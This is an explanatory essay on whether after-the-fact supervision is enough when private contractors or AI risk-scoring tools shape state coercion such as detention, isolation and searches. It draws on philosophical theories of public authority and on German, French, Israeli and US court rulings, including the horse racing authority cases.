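# Private Contractors, AI Tools and State Coercion: Is Supervision After the Fact Enough?

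## Coercive decisions, delegation and the timing of control

Governments in many countries pay private companies to do some law enforcement work. Companies run prisons and immigration detention centres, move prisoners between them and fit electronic tags. Police forces, courts and immigration agencies also buy software that scores people for risk, matches faces or picks out suspects, and a growing share of it uses AI. In both cases, someone outside the government influences whether the state locks a person up, searches them or takes their property.

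The state normally keeps some check on this work. It can require an official's agreement before anything happens. It can also let the company act, or let an official act on the software's output, and review the matter later through inspections, complaints, appeals, contract penalties and lawsuits. Later review costs less and is less disruptive, and few people would want more for rubbish collection or payroll. It is harder to say whether later review protects people well enough when the service consists of force and confinement, partly because "protect", "decide" and even "later" need careful definition.

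### What makes a decision coercive

Anderson's *Coercion as enforcement* compares the two main philosophical accounts of coercion. On the pressure account, one person coerces another by making a threat that changes what the other chooses to do. On the enforcement account, coercion is the power to stop people acting as they wish through force, violence or threats based on them. Anderson argues that the enforcement account is more fundamental for law and politics. It also fits custody well, since a locked cell confines a prisoner whether or not it changes his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who made imprisonment the model case of coercion because it happens to a man "in spite of all his efforts". The entry also gives the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's list of coercive acts, which includes detaining suspects, interning potential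 enemies, and confiscating or destroying property.

A *coercive decision* is a decision by or for the state that confines, searches, restrains, penalises or takes property from a person against their will. This includes decisions by a company guard acting on the state's behalf. The definition excludes refusals. Refusing someone a visa or a housing benefit may do more damage than issuing a parking fine, but it uses no force on the applicant.

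### Why custody differs from a fine

A fine is a single decision, issued on a certain date for a stated sum and a stated reason. The person fined can appeal, and if the appeal succeeds the state can refund the money. A judge also fixes the length of a prison sentence in one ruling, but what imprisonment involves depends on choices that staff make every day afterwards.

Most of those choices are routine. In *The Caretakers of Punishment*, an essay on English prison officers, David Scott lists unlocking cells, counting heads, serving meals, handing out toilet rolls and delivering the post, along with dealing with requests and disciplinary offences. Coercive decisions are mixed in with these chores and involve more judgement than the length of the rulebook suggests. Scott says the Prison Rules are so comprehensive that an officer can use them to justify almost any action, and that enforcing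 all of them would be highly oppressive, so officers enforce some of them, against some people, some of the time. For each incident, an officer must decide whether the conduct breaks a rule, whether to step in and what should follow. *Race, Institutional Rule Breaking, and Disciplinary Response* treats this sequence of decisions as the core of a guard's work.

Scholars disagree about whether this looseness is good. Liebling and Price (2003), in *Prison Officers and the Use of Discretion*, regard flexible use of the rules as a key feature of both the best prison work and its corruption. English prisons, for example, sort prisoners into basic, standard and enhanced levels of privilege to reward good behaviour and deter bad. An officer who overlooks one man's lateness and reports another's may be keeping the peace or playing favourites, and the paperwork could look the same either way. Scott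 is more pessimistic and thinks officers mostly bend rules to secure deference, out of reach of legal accountability.

In Britain, companies run immigration detention centres under contract to the Home Office (the interior ministry), and their staff can make several kinds of coercive decision on the spot. The Home Office's *Searching policy* allows a custody officer to search any detainee, using reasonable force where necessary. Under *The Detention Centre Rules 2001* (2001), where the minister has authorised drug testing, an officer with reasonable grounds may demand a urine sample and keep a detainee who cannot produce one apart from others for up to five hours. The same rules cover isolation, physical force and restraints.

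Running a prison involves *continuing discretion*, in which staff make judgement calls day by day about the same people, rather than one ruling that a court can review once. This makes supervision harder. Dolovich (2005), a legal scholar writing on private prisons, points out that the staff work out of sight of the government that buys their services, and that the monitor's job is never finished because the contract is ongoing. An appeal body can check a fine from the file, but the file on a year in a prison wing is much patchier, and the guards write most of it.

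### Who decides

When an immigration official orders a detainee's transfer and a transport company drives the van, the company is carrying out the official's decision, though its staff still make smaller choices, such as the route or whether to use handcuffs. *Delegation* goes further and means giving an outside body discretion to make the decision itself. A company manager who chooses whether to isolate a detainee after a fight holds delegated power.

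The line between the two is less clear than it sounds, as US contracting policy shows. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued *Circular No. A-76 Revised* in 2003. The circular reserved a decision for government staff if it committed the government to one of several possible courses of action. There was an exception if existing policy already set a range of acceptable decisions and subjected the discretion to "final approval or regular oversight" by officials. In 2011, OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy restated the test in Policy Letter 11-01, changing the wording to "meaningful oversight and, whenever necessary, final approval". Regular oversight after the event could satisfy the older wording by itself, but under the newer wording officials had to consider whether they also needed to approve the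 decision.

The two documents also allowed a company to run a prison, although only an official could send someone there. OFPP treated arresting a person, or sentencing a convict to prison, as governmental by nature, however little discretion it involved. OMB had stated that its policy did not prohibit contracting out the operation of prisons and detention facilities.

In the remaining arrangement, an official decides on the strength of a tool's output. The tool usually comes from a *vendor*, a private company that supplies or runs a tool or service for a public body. Formally there is no delegation, because the official signs the decision. OFPP had already warned agencies about the same problem with human contractors, whose work can come "so close to a final agency product" that it pre-empts the official's judgement. OMB applied a similar idea to AI in memorandum M-25-21 (2025). It classed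 a use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight, and it presumed this for tools that officials rely on in deciding bail or pretrial detention.

How the official uses the output therefore matters. The federal government's personnel office, in OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, took the view that an output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it. Officials may skip this review because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a way that lets human overseers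 stay aware of this bias.

Two invented cases make the contrast between delegation and reliance on a tool easier to hold on to.

**The isolation case.** A company runs an immigration detention centre under a government contract. One Friday evening two detainees argue in a corridor, and a company guard locks one of them in an isolation room for 48 hours. No official approves this beforehand. On Monday a government contract manager reads the log and concludes that the man had done nothing to justify it.

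**The risk-rating case.** Police arrest a woman for shoplifting. A vendor's software compares her record with past cases and rates her at high risk of missing her court date. An official with twenty files to clear that morning sees the rating and orders her detained until a hearing nine days later. At the hearing her lawyer shows that the missed court dates on her record belong to another woman with the same name, and the judge releases her.

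### Before, during and after

*Prior approval* means that a public official must agree to a decision before it takes effect, just as a pharmacist needs a doctor's signed prescription before handing over antibiotics. *Concurrent control* means that someone present or connected remotely can stop or change a decision while it is being carried out, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. *After-the-fact supervision* is any check that starts once the decision has taken effect, including appeal, inspection, audit, contract penalty, damages and prosecution. Contesting a parking ticket is one example.

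INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration*, a statement of principles from the international body of national audit offices, says that checks before the event can prevent damage but create too much work and blur who is responsible. It says that checks after the event make responsibility clear, and may lead to compensation and prevent the breach from happening again. But the declaration is about public money, which a government can often recover. A government cannot give back two days spent in an isolation room, so the case for checking early ought to weigh more in custody than in accounting.

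Real systems mix the timings. The Home Office's instruction to its contractors, Hayson (2025), *Removal from association (detention centre rule 40) and temporary confinement*, together with the 2001 rules, produces roughly this sequence when staff separate a detainee from the others for safety or security:

| Point in time | What has to happen | Type of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before isolation starts | A Home Office manager agrees, unless waiting would be unsafe | Prior approval |
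| Soon after an urgent start | A Home Office manager reviews the company's decision | After-the-fact supervision |
| Within 2 hours | Staff give the detainee written reasons | None in itself, but a complaint needs it |
| Every day | A doctor visits, and the company must end the isolation if the doctor advises it on medical grounds | Concurrent control |
| At 24 hours | A more senior Home Office manager agrees, or the isolation ends | Prior approval of the time that follows |
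| Afterwards | Officials can audit the records and answer complaints | After-the-fact supervision |

In a British removal centre, then, the guard in the isolation case could not have ordered the isolation. In an emergency, the company's manager or an approved senior colleague could have ordered it, but for no more than one day without an official's agreement.

The 24-hour step also shows that one check can be both prior approval and after-the-fact supervision, since it comes before the second day but too late to prevent the first. With any measure that lasts, it helps to ask which hours a check can still prevent and which it can only remedy. An appeal counts as after-the-fact supervision even if it wins an early release, because it starts only after detention has begun, and often only if the detainee manages to start it.

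The risk-rating case is awkward for a different reason. An official formally approved the woman's detention before it began, but if the official simply adopted the rating, nobody examined the evidence until her lawyer did, nine days into the detention.

### What "adequate" can mean

People who disagree about whether supervision is adequate are often applying different standards. One standard is *correction*, which means that somebody puts a wrong decision right before it does lasting harm. This depends mostly on how quickly supervisors act relative to how quickly the harm builds up. A refund after a year may fully correct a parking fine, but in the isolation case, Monday's review came too late to correct anything.

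Another standard is *deterrence*, meaning that the prospect of being caught and punished keeps people from making wrong decisions. A slow check can deter well if it is likely to happen and the penalty is severe enough. But the penalty has to affect the person making the decision. A fine on the company will change how the guard behaves only if the company trains, disciplines or replaces guards because of it. Auditors also treat correction and deterrence as separate goals. INTOSAI lists finding errors early enough to correct individual cases separately from holding people responsible and preventing repeats.

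The last standard is *legitimacy*, or whether the person being coerced is subject to a proper public authority. Thomas Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that only the whole people or a public person may coerce, although he let heads of households inflict lesser punishments. On this standard, the isolation could be wrong even if the guard judged the argument correctly. Israel's Supreme Court struck down a private prison in 2009 on similar grounds. People who think legitimacy depends on control will answer that a guard under firm public direction exercises public authority, even if a private company employs the guard.

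Legal systems draw on these standards in different proportions. In the United States, the *private nondelegation doctrine* is the constitutional rule that a private body may use federal power only under the authority of a public agency. Courts test for *subordination*, meaning that the private body works under an agency that keeps authority over what it does. This doctrine mainly concerns legitimacy, while human rights law focuses more on harm. Under human rights law, a state has a *positive obligation* to protect people from harm by private parties, as well as a duty not to harm them itself. A government that hires a violent company and ignores the complaints can breach that obligation even if no official touches a detainee.

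A system can meet one of the three standards and fail the others. If the man in the isolation case sues and wins a large sum, and the company rewrites its procedures, deterrence has probably worked. But he still spent two days alone, and on Aquinas's view the wrong person locked him in. If an official must approve every isolation but does so by telephone without asking questions, the decisions have a public author, but the requirement stops hardly any of the bad ones. If an independent panel reverses wrongful isolations within the hour but imposes no consequences on anyone, detainees suffer little lasting harm from each mistake, but the guards have no particular reason to make fewer of them.

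## Whether it matters who decides if the state keeps control

Anyone who judges supervision only by how well it corrects and deters mistakes has little reason to care whether a company or a civil servant makes the decision, if officials catch the company's mistakes as reliably as the civil servant's. Some legal and political theorists put legitimacy first and object to a company's guard making the decision at all, however soon an official checks it. If they are right, better inspections, appeals and compensation would never be enough, and the government would have to change who decides.

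### Acting in the public's name

The most developed version of this view comes from Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, law professors in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Inherently Public Goods*, argue that private bodies cannot supply certain goods even in principle. Their main examples are criminal punishment and war. Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University and a long-standing critic of theirs, sets out the reasoning in a review: Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*. Applied to a private prison, it runs roughly like this:

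1. The state may punish people only through someone who acts in the public's name. Acting for the public's benefit is not enough.
2. A person acts in the public's name only by deferring to the public's view of the task in place of his or her own.
3. A contractor's staff do not defer in this way.
4. So a contractor's staff cannot legitimately punish anyone, however well they do it and however closely officials check them.

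The claim about punishment rests on Dorfman and Harel's view that punishment is meant to express the community's condemnation, which only the community can express. If a shopkeeper locked a thief in a storeroom for as long as a court would have jailed him, the thief would lose the right amount of time, but the condemnation would be the shopkeeper's and not the community's.

Dorfman and Harel distinguish two ways of doing a job faithfully. A guard who isolates a prisoner because the guard thinks it best shows "fidelity by reason". The choice may be a good one, but it remains the guard's. If the guard instead asks what the public would have officials do, that is "fidelity by deference", and the choice counts as the state's. Since guards cannot consult a minister before every choice, Dorfman and Harel look to the guard's role. In their view, the guard must belong to a community of officials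 who work out together what the public interest requires, and elected politicians must be able to step in and change how that community works. They call this an "integrative" form.

On this view, after-the-fact supervision checks the wrong thing. In the isolation case, the contract manager asked on Monday whether the guard had a good reason. Even if the reason was excellent, the guard still made the choice. With prior approval, an official makes the decision and the guard carries it out. But officials cannot approve everything that guards decide in a day, so under prior approval they would make only the large decisions.

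Dorfman and Harel also make a milder claim about services of every kind in an earlier article, *Against Privatization as Such* (2015). They argue that privatisation cuts the link between decisions and citizens and so wears away shared responsibility. They treat this as a harm to weigh, one that adds up across many contracts and that nobody would notice by costing each contract separately.

### Other routes to the same conclusion

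Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Privatized State* (2020) without relying on a theory of punishment. Herzog's *Is the privatization of state functions always, and only intrinsically, wrong?* (2023) describes Cordelli's argument as Kantian. Kantians hold that people can be free and equal only under shared public institutions, so the state is not just one possible supplier of order among others. On this view, a private person with discretion over someone else's rights subjects that person to their will, which is the condition the state exists to end.

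Cordelli criticises Dorfman and Harel on this point. As Volokh reports, she thinks their argument has nothing to offer readers who believe punishment is mainly for rehabilitation or retribution. The difference matters in practice because much state custody is not punishment. The man in the isolation case is an immigration detainee, and the woman in the risk-rating case is awaiting a hearing. Dorfman and Harel say that their category is not limited to punishment and war, and that each further function must be examined separately. To cover either case, they need an added premise, which Cordelli does not, that this kind of custody also loses its point in private hands.

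Her objection is also more about the whole system than about any single contract. Maffettone's *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure* quotes her description of privatisation as a transformation of "the identity of government". It is therefore less clear how her objection applies to one contractor in a state that otherwise does its own work.

Dolovich's objection depends much more on what happens to prisoners. She asks whether people deciding under fair conditions could accept a system of punishment, knowing that they might end up in prison themselves. They would reject gratuitous cruelty and punishment harsher than necessary, and she thinks that the profit motive, combined with guards' discretion and weak monitoring, makes both more likely. She applies the same test to public prisons. In principle, then, good enough supervision could answer her objection. Her argument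 supports the conclusion that no supervision is enough only if one adds the factual claim that private prisons cannot be adequately monitored.

### Can anyone act in the public's name?

Volokh doubts that officials' decisions count as the citizens' own. If a friend buys him a present and honestly tries to choose what he would like, he says, the choice is still the friend's. A whole population is harder to represent than one person, since its members disagree. Dorfman and Harel respond with a weaker requirement, that officials need only be representative enough, and add that citizens may agree on procedures while disagreeing on results. Volokh replies that the further they retreat from real agreement, the less sense it makes to treat officials' decisions as the citizens' own.

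Volokh also points to coercion that most people accept even though it fails the test. In the United States, shopkeepers may briefly detain suspected shoplifters, and private citizens may make some arrests. Jurors are private people who apply their own sense of what is reasonable, and a politician who tried to guide them would be committing a crime. Many agencies have members whom elected leaders cannot readily dismiss. Dorfman and Harel accept such agencies as public because the polity chose to insulate them for good reasons. Volokh asks why the polity could not choose to insulate a contractor for equally good reasons.

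The jury is the most awkward of these examples. A defender could answer that a jury gives one verdict in a case run by a judge and then disbands, while prison guards exercise discretion over the same people for years. That seems a real difference, but it concerns how much power someone holds and who can check it. A defender who relies on it has given up the claim that who decides is enough to settle the matter.

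### Can a contractor qualify?

Volokh's older objection is that public employees are private people too. In *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*, Volokh (2012) argues that the state is a network of relationships and has to find people to act for it. These people all start out as private individuals, and the state usually gets their help by paying them. Some of these arrangements are called employment and others contracting out. Both kinds of worker have their own interests and some room to pursue them against the state's wishes. Volokh accepts that different contracts give people different incentives, but he treats that as something to measure.

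Dorfman and Harel can concede most of this, since their test concerns people's roles, not their motives. But by the same test, the staff of a corrupt public prison service may count as private, and a company's employees could count as public officials. They admit this is possible but call it "fantastic". For that to happen, the company would have to give up its commitment to profit, or to its own ideals if it is a charity, and its staff would have to defer to state officials in everything to do with the task. Volokh concludes that they are objecting to certain ways of organising work, which a government could avoid while still hiring a company.

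He adds that a government can write public-law duties into a contract, and a legislature can impose them on every company that does such work. US courts already hold private prisons to the constitutional standards that bind public ones. Dorfman and Harel answer that the state's tasks are underspecified, which leaves broad discretion to whoever performs them. In the isolation case, the contract could allow staff to isolate a detainee only when safety requires it, but the guard would still have to judge whether an argument in a corridor met that standard.

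The disagreement comes down to discretion, and each side seems partly right. Volokh is right that an employment contract does not turn a person into the public's agent, but Dorfman and Harel are right that written instructions do not cover every case, and that it matters who decides the rest and who can direct that person. These points support a more modest requirement than Dorfman and Harel's original one: where instructions do not settle a case, someone whom public authorities can direct should decide it.

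When Israel's Supreme Court struck down a private prison in 2009, the judges held that handing prison powers to a profit-making company violated prisoners' rights to liberty and dignity, whatever the conditions inside. Medina (2010), in *Constitutional limits to privatization*, thinks the outcome defensible but would have preferred a constitutional rule against privatising "core" governmental powers. Such a rule would not depend on showing that prisoners lost something, which is hard to do if a public prison would have treated them identically. But courts would then have to decide which powers are core. Shamir, in *Privatization*, criticises the court more broadly for "institutional fetishism", the assumption that the state and the market each have one natural form. She thinks that each shapes the other and that lawyers should ask how a given arrangement distributes benefits and burdens.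 Her criticism applies only partly to Dorfman and Harel, since they sort institutions by how they work.

### What Germany allowed

Germany's constitution says that, as a rule, civil servants should exercise sovereign powers that form a permanent task. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 January 2012* (2012) applied that rule to hospitals for mentally ill and addicted offenders in the state of Hesse, which had turned them into companies in 2007. In 2008, nurses at one of the hospitals forcibly secluded a patient after an aggressive outburst, and the doctor on duty learned of it afterwards. The patient argued that only public authorities could order forced seclusion.

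He lost, although the judges accepted a good deal of his case. They held that the rule covers private operators too, that carrying out criminal detention is a core function of sovereign power, and that exceptions become harder to justify the more an activity affects fundamental rights. They upheld the arrangement because of these features:

- A public welfare agency owned the companies entirely, directly or through a holding company, so market competition did not pull against patients' treatment and rights.
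- The head of each hospital, the deputies and the other managing doctors remained employees of that agency. Only they could make discretionary decisions that interfered with patients' fundamental rights.
- The companies' own staff could carry out such decisions only under instructions that left them no discretion. In imminent danger they could order a protective measure provisionally, but they had to inform the head without delay.
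- Hesse had a specific reason for the change, which was to keep these hospitals working together with ordinary psychiatric ones and so improve treatment, recruitment and training.
- The contract had to secure the staff, buildings and other resources needed for proper treatment.
- The ministry could issue instructions, demand information and enforce compliance, and company managers could not instruct the head on matters within the head's own responsibility.
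- Parliament's power to scrutinise the arrangement remained unrestricted.

The judges did not say that every item on this list is indispensable, but they did set some general requirements: there must be a specific reason beyond saving money, the authorities must supervise effectively, and parliamentary control must be unrestricted. They left open whether a company with private owners would be acceptable, citing the Israeli judgment that had found a prison run by such a company incompatible with human dignity.

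The judges' account of democratic legitimacy also differs from Dorfman and Harel's. A decision can draw legitimacy from how the decision-maker was appointed and from the laws and instructions that bind them. More of one can make up for less of the other, as long as the total is high enough, and intrusive decisions need a higher total. Control can therefore partly make up for a lack of legitimacy in who decides. The judges even accepted a check after the event for the nurses' emergency decisions, reasoning that the law left nurses little if any discretion and that the duty to report at once would itself discourage misuse.

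The Hesse hospitals look rather like the case that Dorfman and Harel call fantastic. No private owner wanted a profit, and public employees inside each company kept the discretion. In Hesse, twenty doctors and one psychologist exercised that discretion across six hospitals. Seven of them worked at the hospital in this case, which had to maintain 407 places.

### What France forbids

The French rule comes from Article 12 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which says that protecting rights requires a public force, established for everyone's benefit and not for the particular use of those entrusted with it. In *Décision n° 2011-625 DC du 10 mars 2011* (2011), the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews French statutes, relied on Article 12 to strike down parts of a security law. One provision let private bodies film the street beyond the immediate surroundings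 of their own buildings. Others let public authorities hire private operators to run street cameras and watch the pictures. The Council held that each of these provisions made it possible to delegate to a private person "general administrative police" powers inherent in the use of public force. In French law, administrative police means preventing disorder, as opposed to investigating offences.

The law included safeguards. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each contract between an authority and an operator, but did not approve operators' individual decisions in advance. Each contract had to follow an official model. The operator's staff were bound to secrecy and, when they worked for a public authority, had no access to recordings. France still barred the delegation, even though watching a screen is not a coercive decision and the provisions did not let operators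 stop or search anyone.

The rule is narrower than it first looks, because it matters a great deal which task the private party performs. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-940 QPC du 15 octobre 2021* (2021), an official explanation of a later ruling, goes through the main cases:

| Year | Private task | What the Council decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Driving people held in immigration detention | Allowed, because state agents still guard the passengers |
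| 2011 | Watching street cameras for public authorities | Struck down |
| 2018 | Helping police search people entering security zones | Allowed, if police officers' control over the guards is effective throughout |
| 2021 (May) | Patrolling the street | Allowed only right beside the property under guard, with the prefect's permission and no power to search |
| 2021 (October) | Flying back foreigners refused entry | Allowed, because the airline neither decides on the return nor guards or restrains the passenger |

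The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2021-940 QPC of 15 October 2021* (2021) made the ban a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. The Council could therefore apply it to a statute that merely carried out a European directive, although it would normally leave review of such a statute to the European courts.

The security-zone ruling is the clearest on timing, because the Council required police officers to supervise private guards continuously as they worked. In Britain, contractors who drive detainees may also decide whether to handcuff them, but under the 2003 ruling a French state agent in the vehicle would make that decision. Germany and France differ on how far a company may go, but both reserve discretion over force for people appointed by public authorities, apart from the German exception for emergencies.

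### A charity, a state company and two kinds of software

Dorfman and Harel object to a charity running a youth prison as much as to a for-profit operator, because the charity serves its own ideals, even if they are admirable. Cordelli's argument also applies, since the charity's staff still have private discretion over inmates. The Israeli judges objected to handing prison powers to a profit-making company, so their reasoning covers a charity only if any private purpose is enough to violate dignity. For Dolovich's argument to apply, there would need to be evidence that charities also skimp on care. The German judges said it made no difference that the hospitals' holding company lacked non-profit status.

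Whether Dorfman and Harel can object to a state-owned company depends on how it is run. If ministers own the shares but company managers with commercial targets direct the guards, they can object much as before. If public employees make the decisions, as in Hesse, Dorfman and Harel can object only by adding that nobody who works inside a company can belong to the community of officials. That would be hard to defend, because their own test does not depend on legal form.

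Software is further from the cases these theorists had in mind. In the risk-rating case, an official with full public authority signed the detention order, so the argument about contractors applies only with the added premise that an official who adopts a score without assessing the evidence has not really decided. Even then, the vendor is not much like the guard in the isolation case, because its engineers never considered this woman. They chose which data to use and perhaps how high a score should count as high risk, which amounts to a policy on how many needless detentions to accept. The objection would then be that private people wrote a rule for public coercion, and it would weaken if the court or the police had set the threshold.

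In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines several possible grounds for such a right, including people's interest in taking part in a decision and receiving reasons for it. He finds none that supports the right in general, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. On his approach, the woman would object to the quality of the rating, not to its being produced by a machine. But calibration describes a tool's performance over many cases. A well-calibrated tool could still attach another woman's missed court dates to her record, and she would need some way to have that corrected. Huq compares people with machines, while Dorfman and Harel compare public agents with private ones, so a very accurate private tool would satisfy Huq but not them.

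If government statisticians had built the tool, the argument about contractors would not apply, because no private party would be involved. Dorfman and Harel could still object by adding that officials must judge each case themselves, because a program cannot take part in a community that works out what the public interest requires. But governments already fix some coercive outcomes by general rule. When a law sets one penalty for a speeding offence, few people would say that the fine lacks public authority because no official considered the individual driver. A tool that officials design, understand and can change seems similar to such a law. A model that learned its weights from old cases seems less similar, because no official chose the rule it applies, and a minister who dislikes part of that rule may be unable to find that part in the model.

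In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that agencies deserve their wide powers because they have expertise and can adapt to new conditions. An agency undermines the case for its own authority if it automates in a way that loses these qualities. Calo and Citron would let agencies use software, but want them to adopt tools that strengthen that case. Their objection applies whether an agency builds a tool or buys it. They would have much less to object to if the statisticians could explain why the tool had confused two women with the same name, and could fix it that week, than if the police had bought the same tool from a vendor that refused to say how it worked.

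## Private enforcers under agency review in the United States

While the French and German judges first asked what kind of power a company wanted to use, US federal courts applying the private nondelegation doctrine first ask whether the private body is subordinate to the agency overseeing it. In the schemes the Supreme Court upheld in its main cases on this test, private bodies made proposals and waited for officials to adopt them. In newer cases, private bodies investigate and punish people first, and an agency reviews the result later. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether such bodies are subordinate.

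### Coal prices and phone bills

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the doctrine to two disputes about coal. Congress had bound coal producers to wages and hours that the largest producers negotiated with mine workers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court held that letting private businesses regulate their competitors in this way violated the smaller producers' right to due process. Under a later version of the law, regional boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and the commission set the prices.

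*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that telecoms companies must pay into to provide affordable service for people who would otherwise go without. A private non-profit corporation forecasts the fund's expenses and the companies' revenues, and the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), uses the forecasts to set the companies' contributions each quarter. The Court found the corporation subordinate because the FCC appoints its board and approves its budget. The Court also noted that the corporation makes no policy and must follow the FCC's rules, and that anyone with a grievance can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh.

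The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Court answered that the corporation's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this was enough.

An official who approves every forecast without reading it therefore passes the test. The public can then hold that official responsible for the charge, which is a form of legitimacy, but the approval does not ensure that anyone corrects a mistake. The Court's answer also assumes that the official acts first, so the Court did not need to say how the test works when a private decision takes effect before any official has seen it.

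### Who does what in horse racing

That question reached the courts through horse racing. Under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, proposes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which otherwise deals mainly with competition and consumer protection, oversees it. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others must register with the Authority and agree to cooperate with its investigations and searches. Despite this agreement, the Authority's searches, fines and bans are coercive, because anyone who refuses these terms cannot work in the sport.

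Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sets out how the Act divides the work. A private organisation called the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit (HIWU) handles doping cases on the Authority's behalf. With an FTC rule of December 2025 added, the division looks like this:

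| Step | Who acts | FTC's role beforehand | FTC's role afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a rule | The Authority proposes it | Must approve it | Can repeal or change it |
| Investigating and searching | HIWU in doping cases | Approves general rules on how to investigate | None under the Act |
| Issuing a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) | The Authority | Must approve it, since December 2025 | None under the Act |
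| Charging someone and ruling on the charge | HIWU in doping cases | Approves general rules on procedure | Reviews the case only if a penalty follows |
| Imposing a fine or suspension | HIWU in doping cases, in the Authority's name | None in the individual case | Can review it afresh and cancel it |
| Suing for an injunction | The Authority | Must approve it, since December 2025 | None under the Act |

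A penalty applies as soon as the Authority makes its decision, and an appeal alone does not suspend it. An FTC administrative law judge can review the penalty from scratch, and the commissioners can then do the same. During their review, the judge or the commissioners can choose to suspend the penalty by granting a stay.

Duncan describes several cases that followed this sequence. Three investigators went to the home of a woman named Lynch with notice of an alleged doping violation. By her account, they interrogated her coercively in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. She received a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban. She appealed to the FTC, but the appeal ended when she settled with the Authority. In another case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in a trailer. The vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The FTC's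 judge upheld the penalty, and the commissioners declined to review it.

The vet's case is weaker evidence against private enforcement than it first appears. An official reviewed the penalty and agreed with it, and the FTC had approved the rules that made forgetting no excuse. A public inspector applying the same rules might have done the same. The case of Philip Serpe, a trainer, is more relevant to the timing of review. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, the law firm representing him, Serpe began serving a two-year suspension while his appeals were pending.

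### Why the Fifth Circuit found the review too late

When the Fifth Circuit first ruled against the Act in 2022, the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. The FTC told people who objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes that it had no power to question the Authority's view. Congress then gave the FTC power to repeal, add to or change the Authority's rules, and Duncan accepted that this made the Authority subordinate in writing them. The challengers argued that a bad rule could still bind people until the FTC changed it. Duncan replied that the FTC could postpone the rule's starting date.

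On enforcement, Duncan reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*, and Duncan reissued it in June 2026. By the time the FTC cancels a penalty against a horse's owner, the Authority may have opened an investigation, demanded the owner's records, searched the stables, brought a charge, ruled on it and imposed a fine. Duncan counts each of those acts as enforcing the law, and cancelling the penalty reverses only the last one. Because the penalty applies during the appeal, it may already have harmed the owner before the FTC cancels it.

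Some cases never reach the FTC. An owner facing an immediate penalty and a long appeal may prefer to settle for a smaller fine, as Lynch did after appealing. Duncan argues that if enforcement happened only when the FTC confirmed a penalty, nobody would have enforced the Act against an owner who settled, which is plainly untrue. Public prosecutors also settle most of their cases, so pressure to settle is not unique to private enforcers. But a public prosecutor's settlement involves an official, whereas here a private body can accuse someone, bargain and collect the money without an official taking part.

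Duncan also imagines a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts check speeds with their own radar guns, pull drivers over and issue tickets, subject to review by the police department and then the mayor. The club would clearly be enforcing the speed limit, because a traffic stop is itself coercive, even if the ticket is later thrown out.

The Authority's lawyers had two main replies. One was that the FTC could use its new rule-making power to tighten control, for instance by requiring its approval before lawsuits are filed. Duncan answers that Congress divided enforcement between three bodies by statute, and an agency cannot change that division by rule. In a separate part of the Act, on deceptive horse sales, Congress let the Authority only recommend that the FTC act, so Congress knew how to put the agency in charge when it wanted to. In Duncan's view, a rule requiring good grounds for a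 search would not help either, because a private body would still be deciding to search.

The other reply was that the securities industry works in much the same way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, disciplines brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. But the SEC can investigate brokers itself, sue them, take over enforcement, remove FINRA's board members for cause and withdraw its recognition of FINRA. The FTC has no such powers in the Authority's case. Duncan draws a similar contrast with whistleblower suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf but the government can take over the case, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed.

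These comparisons suggest that the Fifth Circuit might accept supervision without prior approval of every step. Most of the powers it found missing would let officials intervene during enforcement or replace the enforcer. But Duncan expresses no opinion on whether the SEC's arrangement is constitutional.

### Why the Sixth Circuit upheld the law

The Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Kentucky, upheld the same statute in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* on 17 December 2025. In its view, a private body may help carry out federal law as long as the agency keeps ultimate authority. The Congressional Research Service explains that under the ruling the Authority "may not impose a sanction without oversight", because the FTC's judge, and possibly the commissioners, can review every sanction afresh. The court also thought the FTC could constrain investigations by rule, give suspects stronger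 procedural rights, or require the Authority to ask permission before any enforcement action.

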